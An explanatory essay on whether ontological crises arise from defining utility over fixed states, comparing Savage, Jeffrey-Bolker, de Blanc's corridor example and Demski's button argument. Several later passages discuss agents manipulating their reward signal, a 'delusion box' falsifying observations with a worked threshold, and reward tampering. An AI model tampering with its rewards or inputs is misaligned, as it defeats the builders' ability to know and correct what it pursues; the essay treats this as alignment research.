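# Do ontological crises arise only because utility is defined over a fixed set of states?

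## Two ways to assign value: to states of the world or to propositions

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will bring about. An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company or a computer program. In the usual form of the theory, probabilities represent the agent's beliefs, and a utility function represents its goals by giving each possible outcome a number, higher for better. The agent should take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

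The outcomes come from the agent's own model of the world. The agent's ontology is the set of things, states and distinctions in that model, and an agent that learns enough will sometimes have to change it.

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces the ontology in which it stated its goals. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagined a machine taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. Its builders then give it a quantum model. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in that model and may not appear in it, so the old utility function no longer has an input. The machine needs a translation of its goal before it can plan. Finding what in the new model corresponds to the things the old goal was about is called ontology identification. De Blanc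 remarked that people face such crises too.

Some writers attribute ontological crises to defining utility on a fixed set of complete states of the world. They point to a rival theory, from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, which assigns value to propositions instead. Whether they are right depends on details of both theories.

### Savage's states, consequences and acts

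The state-based theory that most decision theorists start from comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage divided a decision problem into states, consequences and acts. A state of the world settles everything relevant that the agent does not control. A consequence is anything that may happen to the agent. An act is a function that assigns one consequence to each state.

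In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has already broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | five-egg omelet |

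Suppose the cook gives a six-egg omelet a utility of 10, the same omelet with a saucer to wash 9, a five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash 7, and the loss of everything 0. If the egg is good with probability 0.9, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and using the saucer has 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.8, so the bowl is slightly better. If the probability is 0.8, the expected utilities are 8 and 8.6, so the saucer is better.

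Here utility is a function of consequences, and each consequence depends on both the act and the state. If the description of the state includes the act and its consequence, utility becomes a single function from complete descriptions of the world to numbers. This is what people usually mean by a utility function on states, and de Blanc stated the problem in this form.

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain postulates, there is a probability for the states and a utility for the consequences such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The proof needs a very rich stock of acts. In *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu drew attention to its assumption that every consequence has a constant act, which yields that consequence in every state. For example, a traveller may reach the airport and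 find the flight cancelled. One consequence of choosing the plane is arriving by plane at a certain hour, and the constant act would deliver that arrival even in the state where the plane never leaves. Gaifman and Liu proved that two constant acts of unequal value are enough if the theory has to cover only acts with finitely many consequences. The problem can therefore be fixed, and it is not by itself a reason to give up states.

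Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, listed three demands that Savage's theory makes on the description of a problem. An act must determine a definite consequence in each state, the value of a consequence must not depend on the state in which it comes about, and the probability of a state must not depend on the act. Health insurance violates the second condition, because a given income may be worth more to someone who is ill and has to pay for help, or less to someone too ill to enjoy it. The remedy is to describe consequences in more detail, adding family support, state services, the person's psychological wellbeing, and so on until the description includes everything that matters. Taken to its end, this requires the agent to list complete outcomes before it values anything.

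Savage treated ignorance similarly, by dividing the states more finely. If a cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, he wrote, the problem has four states instead of two, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question. This solution works for every question the cook can formulate in advance, but not for one that uses a concept the cook does not yet have, though Savage thought it obvious that it works in general.

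Savage knew that nobody can list every possible state of the world. The proverb "Look before you leap", carried to its extreme, would require a person to choose one detailed policy for their whole life, taking every possible state into account. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous", since nobody can plan even a picnic that way. His theory therefore applies to what he called "small worlds", simplified decision problems in which the agent can consider every possibility beforehand. He had no general criteria for choosing a small world and believed the choice was a matter of judgment and experience.

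This restriction bears on ontological crises. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore 2017) asks whether a person who considers one event more likely than another may reasonably reverse that opinion when new information replaces her state space. She may not in a small world, where she has already considered everything she could learn, but she may in science, where she has not. Newton, for example, can't be blamed for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once. An agent in an ontological crisis has learned something that its small world did not contain, so a defender of Savage can answer that the crisis is outside the theory's scope and is not a defect in it. That answer is fair, but it leaves the agent without guidance, and the rival theory has an advantage only if it provides some.

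### Jeffrey and Bolker's propositions

Jeffrey started from the idea that the difference between states and consequences depends on who is looking. In Bradley's example, rain is a state of the world for a farmer but a consequence for a shaman who dances to bring it on. Jeffrey therefore made propositions the objects of both belief and desire. There is another reason to distrust the idea of a final outcome. One of Savage's examples of a consequence was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990) points out in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* that how good the swim is depends on whether the swimmer gets cramp, and how bad the cramp is depends on whether he drowns, so the value of the swim already reflects beliefs about what will follow.

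The theory begins with a Boolean algebra, which is a collection of propositions closed under "and", "or" and "not": if "it rains" and "it is cold" belong to it, so do "it rains and is cold", "it rains or is cold" and "it does not rain". It contains one proposition that is necessarily true and one that is necessarily false. The agent's preferences rank every proposition except the necessarily false one. To prefer X to Y is, roughly, to regard the news that X is true as better than the news that Y is true. Each ranked proposition has a probability P and a desirability U, and for incompatible X and Y the two are related by

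U(X or Y) = [P(X)U(X) + P(Y)U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

The desirability of "X or Y" is the average of the desirabilities of X and Y, each weighted by its probability given that one of them is true.

An agent might assign rain tomorrow a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of 2, and dry weather a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of 10. The value of tomorrow as a whole is then 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 10 = 8. The agent might next divide dry weather into warm and cool.

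| Proposition | Probability | Desirability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Dry and warm | 0.5 | 11 | 5.5 |
| Dry and cool | 0.25 | 8 | 2 |
| Dry (warm or cool) | 0.75 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Any weather | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The three products at the top still add up to 8 because the products for warm and cool add up to the product for dry. The result is the same if we instead group cool with rain. "Rain or cool" has probability 0.5 and desirability (0.5 + 2) / 0.5 = 5, "dry and warm" has probability 0.5 and desirability 11, and the average of 5 and 11 is 8. Redescribing its options more coarsely or finely therefore does not change how the agent values them.

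Bolker showed which preferences can be represented by numbers of this kind. In Broome's presentation, the preferences must form a complete ranking, be continuous in a technical sense, and satisfy two further axioms. One of these, averaging, applies to incompatible propositions X and Y. If the agent prefers X to Y, "X or Y" must rank strictly between them. If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it must also be indifferent between each of them and "X or Y".

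Impartiality concerns a test of whether two equally desirable propositions are equally probable, which combines each with a third proposition and compares the results. Let X and Y both have desirability 4, with probabilities 0.25 and 0.5, and let Z have desirability 10 and probability 0.25. Then "X or Z" has desirability 7 and "Y or Z" has desirability 6, because Y is more probable than X and so lowers the average more. If X and Y were equally probable, the two combinations would be equally desirable. The axiom requires the test to give the same result for any third proposition that is incompatible with both, provided the agent is not indifferent between it and them. Broome conceded that this explanation relies on the theory the axiom is meant to support, and added that the same is true of one of Savage's postulates.

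Bolker proved that, given these axioms and an algebra that meets two further conditions, a suitable P and U exist, though the preferences do not always determine a unique pair. The construction does not use Savage's gambles. A gamble may make fine weather the outcome of a coin landing heads, even though a coin cannot affect the weather, whereas propositions joined by "or" keep the probabilities the agent actually gives them.

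The algebra must be complete, which means that even an infinite collection of incompatible propositions has a disjunction. It must also be atomless, which matters more here. In an atomless algebra, every proposition except the necessarily false one can be divided into stronger propositions that are not necessarily false either. The weather table is therefore only a fragment of such an algebra, since "dry and warm" must divide into more specific propositions such as "dry, warm and windy", and so on without end. As an example of a whole atomless algebra, suppose a point falls somewhere on a line, and let the propositions be regions where it might fall, with two regions counting as the same if they differ by a set of zero length. Any region can be cut into smaller ones. A single location has no length, so it counts as the necessarily false proposition, and the algebra contains no complete description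 of where the point falls. An atomless algebra therefore has no equivalent of Savage's final consequences, and every desirability is an average over finer possibilities, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are.

The axioms also exclude propositions of probability zero, apart from the necessarily false one. Suppose the agent prefers X to an incompatible Y, and Y has probability zero. The formula makes U(X or Y) equal to U(X), but averaging requires "X or Y" to be strictly worse than X. We also can't recover a desirability for Y from the products in the table, since that would mean dividing zero by zero. Bolker's defence was that an agent can leave out of the algebra anything it thinks has no chance of being true. An agent that is certain it never snows where it lives has no desirability for snow, and if it later sees snow, its earlier preferences don't rank it. The same rule affects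 agents who valued something that turns out to be impossible.

The best-known objection to the theory concerns choice. Two selfish twins each decide whether to act nicely or nastily. Each gets 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. If each is 90 per cent likely to act as the other does, acting nicely has a desirability of 4.5 and acting nastily 1.6. Yet neither twin's act affects the other's, and acting nastily gives the higher payoff whatever the other does. Broome accepted that this may count against the theory as an account of decision, but argued that it does not count against the theory as an account of value, since a twin who learned that she was going to be nice would be right to be pleased. Ontological crises raise a question about value, so what follows does not depend on answering the objection.

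### The claim, and three tests for it

The case for blaming states draws on *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, a 2020 post by the alignment researcher Abram Demski. Demski argues against a view he calls reductive utility, on which an agent's beliefs range over the possible physical configurations of the universe and its utility is a function of those configurations. He also objects to requiring that function to be computable, using the example of a button whose pressing can be put off forever. He recommends Jeffrey and Bolker's approach instead. Broome explains propositions as sets of possible worlds, but Demski stresses that the axioms don't require worlds, because a world would just be a proposition specific enough to settle everything, and an atomless algebra contains no such proposition. The agent can then have beliefs about anything it can think about, and the approach treats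 quarks as no more basic than tables and chairs.

The argument implies that ontological crises arise only because utility is a function on a fixed set of states, and that they disappear if preferences attach to propositions. The weather example shows why this is attractive. Suppose an agent's complete states are "rain" and "dry", and it discovers that dry days differ in temperature. "Dry" is then no longer a complete state, and the utility function assigns no value to the states that replace it. If the agent values propositions instead, "dry" is still a proposition and can keep its value of 10.

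In a review published with Demski's post, the reviewer agreed that the ontology problem is real but found in Jeffrey and Bolker "some hint of a solution at best". A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent builds its propositions and how their desirabilities change with experience. The reviewer also thought the move to their approach unnecessary, since another framework could handle the problem while keeping utility functions.

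The complaint about sufficiency rests on the fact that Bolker's theorem concerns only one algebra. The theory covers an agent that learns which of the algebra's propositions are true. For example, an agent that learns tomorrow will be dry raises its value for tomorrow from 8 to 10. But none of the axioms mentions two algebras, so none requires an agent that acquires new propositions to keep 10 as the value of "dry". If the agent does keep that value, along with the probabilities in the table, the formula requires that 0.5 × U(warm) + 0.25 × U(cool) equal 7.5. Desirabilities of 11 and 8 satisfy this, but so do 10 and 10, or 12 and 6. Atomlessness does not settle which values the agent should adopt, because it puts every finer proposition into the algebra from the start, already ranked. An agent that satisfies the axioms in full therefore has no new distinctions left to discover, much like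 an agent in one of Savage's small worlds.

After an agent's model changes, its values can be *defined* without being *determined*, and judging the claim requires keeping these apart. Values are defined if the new model has some value for each option open to the agent. This is easy to achieve, because an agent could give every new proposition a desirability of 8 and the formula would hold. Values are determined if the old preferences fix what the new values are. The agent that has just learned to tell warm days from cool ones does not have determined values, because its old ranking of rain and dry weather is compatible with liking heat, disliking it, or being indifferent to it.

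Values are *faithful* if they still concern what they concerned before, and they can fail to be faithful even when they are defined and determined. De Blanc considered avoiding ontological crises by defining utility on the agent's percepts, the inputs it receives, because the set of possible input sequences stays the same when the agent's picture of the world changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, works this way and always tries to maximise the values arriving in its reward channel. Such an agent has a value for every option under any physics, and its old utility function determines that value. De Blanc still found the approach unsatisfactory. The builders of the temperature machine care about the region of space, but the reward signal is only a proxy for it, and an agent whose utility depends on the signal may try to manipulate the system that produces it.

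## A corridor that turns out to be longer than the agent thought

The machine that has to move from classical to quantum physics is hard to analyse, but De Blanc worked through a much simpler case in full. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and if it tries to step past an end it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, so the two middle cells look alike to it. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

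Most people would say that the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc agreed, though he allowed that it might conceivably stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than expected. He wanted a general procedure that would give this answer and that a programmer could run before switching the agent on.

### Translating the utility function

The procedure applies to finite models whose states the agent does not observe directly. At each time step the agent sends out a motor symbol (here "left" or "right"). The model then enters a new state, which depends on the previous state and the motor symbol, and the agent receives a sensor symbol, which depends only on the new state. Both steps may involve chance, so a model consists of a table of transition probabilities for each motor symbol and a table of sensor probabilities. De Blanc treated the motor and sensor symbols as fixed features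 of the agent's body, so only the states change when the model does.

The translation uses a function φ that maps each new state to a probability distribution over the old states, since a new state may have no exact counterpart. If U is the old utility function, the utility of a new state s is the average of U under φ(s). De Blanc required φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have nearly the same structure, φ should match their states nearly one to one.

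To find such a φ, de Blanc added a second function, from old states to new ones, and asked how well each model can simulate the other. Suppose the agent is in the third of the five cells and steps right. The new model puts it in the fourth. To simulate this in the old model, we translate the third cell into old states with φ, apply the old rule for stepping right, and translate the result back with the second function. The more probability the result gives to the fourth cell, the better φ is. The criterion applies this test to every action in both directions, and also compares what the agent would see.

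The measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P is the true distribution and Q the approximation, it is the sum, over all outcomes, of P × log(P/Q). It is zero when P and Q agree. If P is certain of an outcome to which Q gives a probability of one half, the error is one bit, and if Q gives that outcome no chance at all, the error is infinite. De Blanc used a hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. It found several local optima, meaning solutions that no small change improves. This is the best φ from ten runs:

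| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old goal gave old cell 4 a utility of 1 and every other cell 0, so the bottom row of the table lists the new utilities. The agent should stand in the fifth cell, as intuition suggests.

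De Blanc observed that translating a state and then translating it back nearly recovers the original. This holds at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle. An agent in new cell 3 comes back to cell 3 with probability 0.276, which is lower than its probability of ending up in cell 2 (0.360) or cell 4 (0.355). The simulated step to the right is also inaccurate. It puts the agent at the right end with probability 0.496 and in cell 4, where the agent actually goes, with probability 0.360. These errors don't matter to an agent that wants to be at the right end.

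### A goal in the second cell

Now suppose the agent's goal was to stand in the second cell. Its new utilities are the second row of the table: 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. What justifies the value 0.503?

Part of the explanation is that the corridor looks the same if we swap left and right, so the mirror image of any φ fits exactly as well as φ does. If there is a single best φ, it must be its own mirror image, and so must divide the middle cell equally between old cells 2 and 3, which the middle cell resembles equally. The 0.503 is therefore probably one half plus a small error left by the search.

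If the agent uses this number as a utility, however, it must be indifferent between standing in the middle cell and taking a gamble that puts it in cell 2 with a 50.3 per cent chance and at one of the ends otherwise. If it starts at the right end and has time for only two steps, it should walk to the middle and count that as half a success. But an agent in the middle cell knows exactly where it is, and it has no reason to value being there.

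We might instead read 0.503 as reflecting uncertainty about what the goal meant. In the old corridor, the second cell was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. If the goal meant the first description, the agent should now go to cell 2, and if it meant the second, the agent should go to cell 3. An agent that gave the first reading a probability of p would value cell 2 at p and cell 3 at 1 − p. The ratio of 1 to 0.503 corresponds to a p of about two thirds, but nothing in the goal or the discovery supports that figure. Even if something did, φ could not take it into account, because φ depends only on the structure of the models and is the same for every goal.

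When the paper appeared, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* agreed that the problem was important but thought that changing ontologies raised so many hard philosophical questions that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why the paper used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, since it gives a different result when P and Q are swapped. The choice of measure does not affect the half, because any measure that treats left and right alike and has a single best fit would give the same value. The philosophical objection is harder to answer, because the program produced a precise value where the agent's goal provided no basis for one. De Blanc himself called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and hoped that the paper would open discussion of the subject.

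The paper also suggested finding out how people handle such changes. According to the LessWrong post *ontological crisis in humans*, people in practice keep their old picture of the world and their old goals, and add rules of thumb that apply the new physics in limited circumstances. Someone who did this in the corridor would still think of four cells but remember that the walk takes an extra step. That is enough to reach the right end, but if the goal were the second cell, where they ended up would depend on which end they usually counted from.

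### The same corridor in propositions

If the agent's preferences attach to propositions, "I see the right end" belongs to both the old algebra and the new one, because the agent's sensors have not changed. In both, it is true exactly when the agent is in the last cell. The original goal therefore needs no translation, although translating it with φ gives the same result.

The second cell is different. In the old algebra, "I am one step from the left end" and "I am two steps from the right end" are a single proposition, because in a corridor of four cells neither can be true without the other. The agent gave that proposition one desirability, say 1. In the new algebra they are two incompatible propositions. We can't work out from the old preferences which of them mattered, because the agent never ranked one against the other.

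The proposition "I see neither end" also belongs to both algebras and looks like a promising further constraint. Suppose that when the agent sees neither end, it thinks it is equally likely to be in any of the cells from which neither is visible. In the old corridor, the proposition then has a desirability of 0.5, the average of 1 for the second cell and 0 for the third. In the new corridor, it covers three cells, so if it keeps its desirability of 0.5, theirs must add up to 1.5. If cell 2 has a desirability of 1 and cell 4 has 0, the middle cell must have 0.5.

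This is almost exactly the value that φ gave, and it is the closest thing to a justification for 0.503. But that justification relies on assumptions that the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms do not supply, and one of them is doubtful. The agent valued seeing neither end at 0.5 only because it meant an even chance of being in the second cell, and on either reading of the goal, that chance is now one in three.

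| Way of carrying over the goal | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | "I see neither end" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the left end | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Two steps from the right end | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| De Blanc's φ | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The agent could have avoided the difficulty by allowing from the start that the corridor might have five cells, because it would then have ranked the two descriptions as separate propositions. An agent with a utility function on states could have done the same by including "third cell of five" among its states. If either agent overlooked this possibility, it has no determined value for the second cell, and we cannot say whether a new value is faithful without knowing why the agent wanted to be there. The agent that uses propositions at least finds that it has a choice to make, whereas the agent that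 applies φ just receives a number.

### Valuing only what the agent observes

The sensor readings caused no problem in either version, so one could define utility on them alone. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a general form of this approach. It extends AIXI by removing the reward channel and assigning utility directly to finite or infinite histories of actions and observations. The utility function has to satisfy a continuity condition, or there may be no best policy.

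A history can describe the second cell by the route to it. Seeing the left end and then stepping right once leads to cell 2 in either corridor. Seeing the right end and then stepping left twice led to cell 2 in the old corridor but leads to cell 3 in the new one. If the builder gave both histories a utility of 1, they still have that utility, and the agent is equally satisfied in two different cells. A third history, seeing the right end, stepping left three times and still seeing neither end, was impossible in a corridor of four cells, so the builder had no reason to give it any particular value. In the new corridor it leads to cell 2, so that cell can have two values, depending on how the agent got there. The utility function is still defined and determined, but it no longer tracks the cell the builder had in mind.

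In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) discussed Ring and Orseau's formal version of de Blanc's worry about manipulation, in which a "delusion box" lets an agent alter its own observations. Suppose that an agent would get a reward of 1 in every period by using the box and an average of 0.8 without it, and let P be the agent's probability that the box exists. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most 0.8P + (1 − P), so the agent prefers the box once P is above about 0.83. If the box is real, exploration can raise P above that threshold. An agent in the corridor that values only the sight of the right end could use the box to see it from any cell. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) studied when agents have a reason to interfere with the process that rewards them, and proposed design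 principles to remove that reason.

Hibbard's remedy was to define utility on the model that the agent learns from its observations. The builder specifies what matters, for example by describing a person, and the agent looks for structures in its model that fit the description. Hibbard gave two examples but no general proof, and acknowledged that the agent fails, or has to keep searching, if nothing fits. In the corridor, "the cell from which I see the right end" has a match. But "the second cell" fits one cell counting from the left and another counting from the right, so the agent still has the problem that φ was supposed to solve.

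Another proposal, *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, avoids both the delusion box and the translation but requires more work from the builder. It defines rewards through experiments that the agent could carry out, even if the agent seldom does. Two states count as different only if some experiment could tell them apart, so the reward has a value in every model that predicts the results of experiments. For the second cell, one experiment is to check that neither end is visible, step left and see whether the left end appears. Another is to step right twice and see whether the right end appears on the second step and not before. In the old corridor, both experiments succeed only in cell 2. In the new one, the first succeeds only in cell 2 and the second only in cell 3. The old goal is consistent with both, so the builder has to choose between them. The post considers ways of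 extending a reward from one ontology to all the others, such as preferring the simplest extension, but leaves the question open, and its author doubted that de Blanc's φ yields a reward of this kind.

### Utility as a variable in a causal model

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) treats utility as part of what an agent believes about the world. The agent uses causal models, in which equations determine the value of each variable from the values of others. It spreads its belief over several such models and has fallback beliefs, which it adopts if it observes something that none of its current models can explain.

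In one of their examples, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras. In his model, people hunt the snakes until none are left, which gives him a utility of −1, the cost of the bounty, compared with −2 if he does nothing. In fact, people also breed cobras to collect the money. The snake population doubles and his utility is −5, a result his model could not have produced. He adopts the correct model and withdraws the bounty.

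Halpern and colleagues treat utility as one of the variables, with its own equation in each causal model. When the governor changes models, he adopts the new model's utility equation too, so his values are always defined. This works because the framework fixes the variables and their possible values beforehand. Breeding was already one of the variables, although the governor ignored it. The framework does not require a new model's utility equation to resemble the old one. In another example, three models differ only in their utility equations, and an agent that considers only the two wrong models switches between two actions forever. *Subjective Causality* (2024) shows how preferences over interventions can reveal a causal model, probabilities and a utility function, but those are the agent's preferences under its current beliefs.

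To represent the corridor this way, we would have to include a fifth position from the start. One five-cell model might place the utility in cell 2 and another in cell 3, and the agent's fallback beliefs would determine which model it adopted. Halpern and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that agents can observe their own utility, in which case the agent could walk to cell 2 and check whether the utility is there. This assumption may suit a person who will know from her own satisfaction whether she has found the spot she liked. But a machine whose builders care about its position has no such satisfaction to observe unless they install a signal, and that signal would be the sort of proxy de Blanc wanted to avoid. The definitions even allow an action that sets the utility variable directly, though none of the examples includes one.

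The last part of the model concerns agents that know their own models may be incomplete. Such an agent estimates how likely each action is to produce a surprise, and uses a single number, v*, for the value of whatever follows a surprise. If an action has a 10 per cent chance of a surprise, v* is 20, and the action is otherwise worth 10, its value is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. The agent can therefore account for an ontological crisis before it happens. But v* is only a guess about how well things will go afterwards. Once the agent had found the fifth cell, v* would not help it decide which of the middle cells it had wanted.

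## A button that can be put off forever

In the corridor example, the problem began when the agent changed its model. Abram Demski's argument against utility functions applies even to an agent whose model never changes, because the argument is about what the agent would have to calculate.

### Reductive utility

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski argued against reductive utility, the view that a world is a possible physical configuration of the universe and utility is a computable function of worlds. Computable means that a program can calculate the utility of any world to any accuracy we choose. Demski had heard people defend the view only in conversation and acknowledged that he might be attacking a straw man, but he expected that many people shared a good part of its assumptions.

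The view makes some values awkward to state. If worlds are arrangements of quarks and an agent cares about beauty, its utility function has to contain a beauty detector that works on arrangements of quarks. Once the agent knows where all the quarks are, it can't be uncertain about what is beautiful, because the function already determines that. And if physicists replace quarks with something else in their theories, the detector has no input, which is the same problem de Blanc's temperature machine has.

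Demski's alternative starts from the agent, which infers both tables and quarks from what it senses. The agent can therefore value an intact table without having any opinion about which arrangements of quarks count as one. On the reductive view, the agent first has a utility for each world and calculates a proposition's value by averaging over the worlds in which it is true, whereas on the Jeffrey–Bolker view, the agent values propositions directly and those values must satisfy the averaging formula. Demski found it hard to believe that people have a utility function even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

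Demski did not discuss ontological crises in the post, and he gave no rule for carrying values from one model to another. In a later comment he explained that he had set up "a false dichotomy" to illustrate three separate points: that beliefs can attach directly to propositions, that utility can too, and that uncomputable utility functions look strange on worlds but natural as a by-product of coherent expectations. All three concern a single model. He came closer to the subject when he replied to a commenter that an agent never finishes imagining a world, because it can always add another fact or a new concept. People can add atoms and quarks to their ontology, he wrote, without necessarily changing the rest of their picture. That is true of someone who learns about atoms and still wants the table intact, but not of the agent that wanted the second cell, because the discovery of a fifth cell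 split what it wanted.

### Why no program can value a whole history

Demski illustrates the computability assumption with an agent that has a button. The agent gets 10 if it ever presses the button, no matter when, and −10 if it never does. We can write the history of the world as an endless string of digits, with 0 for a day without a press and 1 for a day with one. A program could read the string and print 10 when it finds a 1. But if the string is all zeros, the program reads forever without printing anything.

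No program can compute the utility of every history to within 1. Suppose one could. Given the endless string of zeros, whose utility is −10, it must eventually stop and print a number between −11 and −9, having read only finitely many digits, say the first thousand. Now give it a history in which the first press comes on day 1,001. It reads the same thousand zeros and prints the same number, but the correct answer is 10. The same argument works for any number of digits.

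We could describe the histories differently by adding a digit at the front, which is 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if not. The program would then need to read only that digit. Demski pointed out that this language contains a string that describes nothing, namely a 1 followed by endless zeros. He challenged a critic to find a language that makes the utility computable, covers every world and has no invalid strings. No such language exists if each world has exactly one description. A program that recognised the history without a press after reading some number of digits would also give −10 to every other string that starts with those digits, though each of those strings would describe a history in which the agent does press the button.

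Demski acknowledged that a supporter of reductive utility might be glad to exclude such preferences because they produce paradoxes. But if someone could reasonably want the button pressed at some point, the computability assumption is too strong.

### Updating an expectation instead

An agent that values propositions needs a probability that it will ever press the button, which it revises as the days pass, but it does not need to evaluate a whole history. In Demski's illustration, the agent initially gives a probability of 2^−(n+1) to pressing the button for the first time on day n, so 1/4 for the first day, 1/8 for the second and so on. These add up to 1/2, which leaves a probability of 1/2 that it never presses the button.

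If the first day passes without a press, the agent discards the 1/4 it had given to that day. That leaves 1/4 for a later press and 1/2 for no press, so the probability of a press is one third. The expected value is then 10 × 1/3 − 10 × 2/3 = −3.33. After k days without a press, the probability of a press is 1/(2^k + 1).

| Days without a press | Probability that the agent ever presses | Expected value |
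|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |

The values satisfy the averaging formula. At the start, the agent has a 0.25 chance of pressing on the first day, which is worth 10, and a 0.75 chance of reaching the second day without a press, which is worth −3.33, so the average is 0. The agent would press the button immediately, because pressing is worth 10 and waiting is worth less.

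The example is a good argument against requiring a utility function to be computable, but not against utility functions in general. Averaging the uncomputable function on histories over the histories that are still possible gives exactly the numbers in the table. Demski mentioned in passing that one could do the same in standard probability theory. A defender of states can therefore keep them by dropping the computability assumption.

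The agent's ontology also stays the same. "The agent does not press the button on day 2" was in the algebra from the beginning, and the agent only learned that it was true. The example therefore doesn't show what an agent should do with a proposition it had never ranked.

### Prices for beliefs and values

Demski's preferred position rests on the theory of logical induction. In standard probability theory, an agent immediately knows every logical consequence of what it believes. If it knows a program's code, for example, it must be certain whether the program will ever stop, however hard that is to work out. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, proposed a standard for agents that are still working out the consequences of their beliefs. Such an agent assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and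 revises these probabilities day by day.

The standard treats probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so an agent that gives the statement a probability of 50 per cent must be willing to buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and the agent prices A at 40 cents, B at 40 cents and "A or B" at 90 cents. A trader can sell the agent a share in "A or B" for 90 cents and buy one share each in A and B for a total of 80 cents. Whatever turns out to be true, the payouts cancel and the trader keeps 10 cents. Roughly speaking, the agent is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited money from it while risking only a finite amount and using a strategy that a computer can run in a feasible amount of time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe how agents that meet this condition also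 learn from experience and trust their own reasoning.

Demski extended the idea from beliefs to values. The agent's expectation of utility becomes another price, which the agent may revise in any way that does not make it too easy to exploit. The agent can have this expectation without having a utility function. A commenter objected that traders can converge on a probability because there is a correct answer, whereas there is no correct answer about utility. Demski replied that rewards could serve as payouts on shares in utility. Without any payouts, the shares would settle at a subjective price, like collectors' items, and trading would still make the prices more and more coherent.

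That reply shows how much the theory leaves open when the ontology changes. Suppose the agent discovers that it can press the button either lightly or firmly, and thinks the two equally likely. If a press is still worth 10, the prices for a light press and a firm press must average 10, but, as with warm and cool days, many pairs do, such as 10 and 10 or 20 and 0. If the shares never pay out, a trader can't profit from the agent's choice between them. The standard also applies only in the long run. A proof in *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer account of the theory, uses the fact that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. So no price the agent adopts in the week after its discovery can violate the standard. Logical induction defines the agent's values at every moment, but determines them only to the extent that something outside the agent pays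 out.

### An agent that always means to press it tomorrow

Demski admitted a further problem with logical induction. In the simple version of the example, the agent presses the button if it has any doubt that it will press it later. But if waiting has some benefit, such an agent "could totally procrastinate forever".

Suppose that pressing the button is worth 10 on the first day and 10 per cent more on each day after that, while never pressing it is still worth −10. An agent that is 98 per cent sure it will press the button on some later day expects at least 0.98 × 11 − 0.02 × 10 = 10.58 from waiting, compared with 10 from pressing now, so it waits. The same reasoning applies each day with higher payoffs, so if the agent remains 98 per cent sure, it never presses the button.

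An agent with the probabilities in the table would not put off the button forever. Waiting would be worth about −2.6 to it on the first day, and its confidence that it will ever press the button would fall towards zero over time. A logical inductor's confidence need not fall in this way. It can learn from its own record that it doesn't press the button the next day, but no number of days can refute the claim that it will do so eventually. Logical induction does not guarantee that the agent's beliefs about such claims converge on the truth. Demski compared the agent's belief to the belief in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than 1, 2, 3 and every other ordinary number. Their existence is consistent with the usual axioms of arithmetic, and the agent's belief that it will eventually press the button is consistent in the same way, even though that day never arrives.

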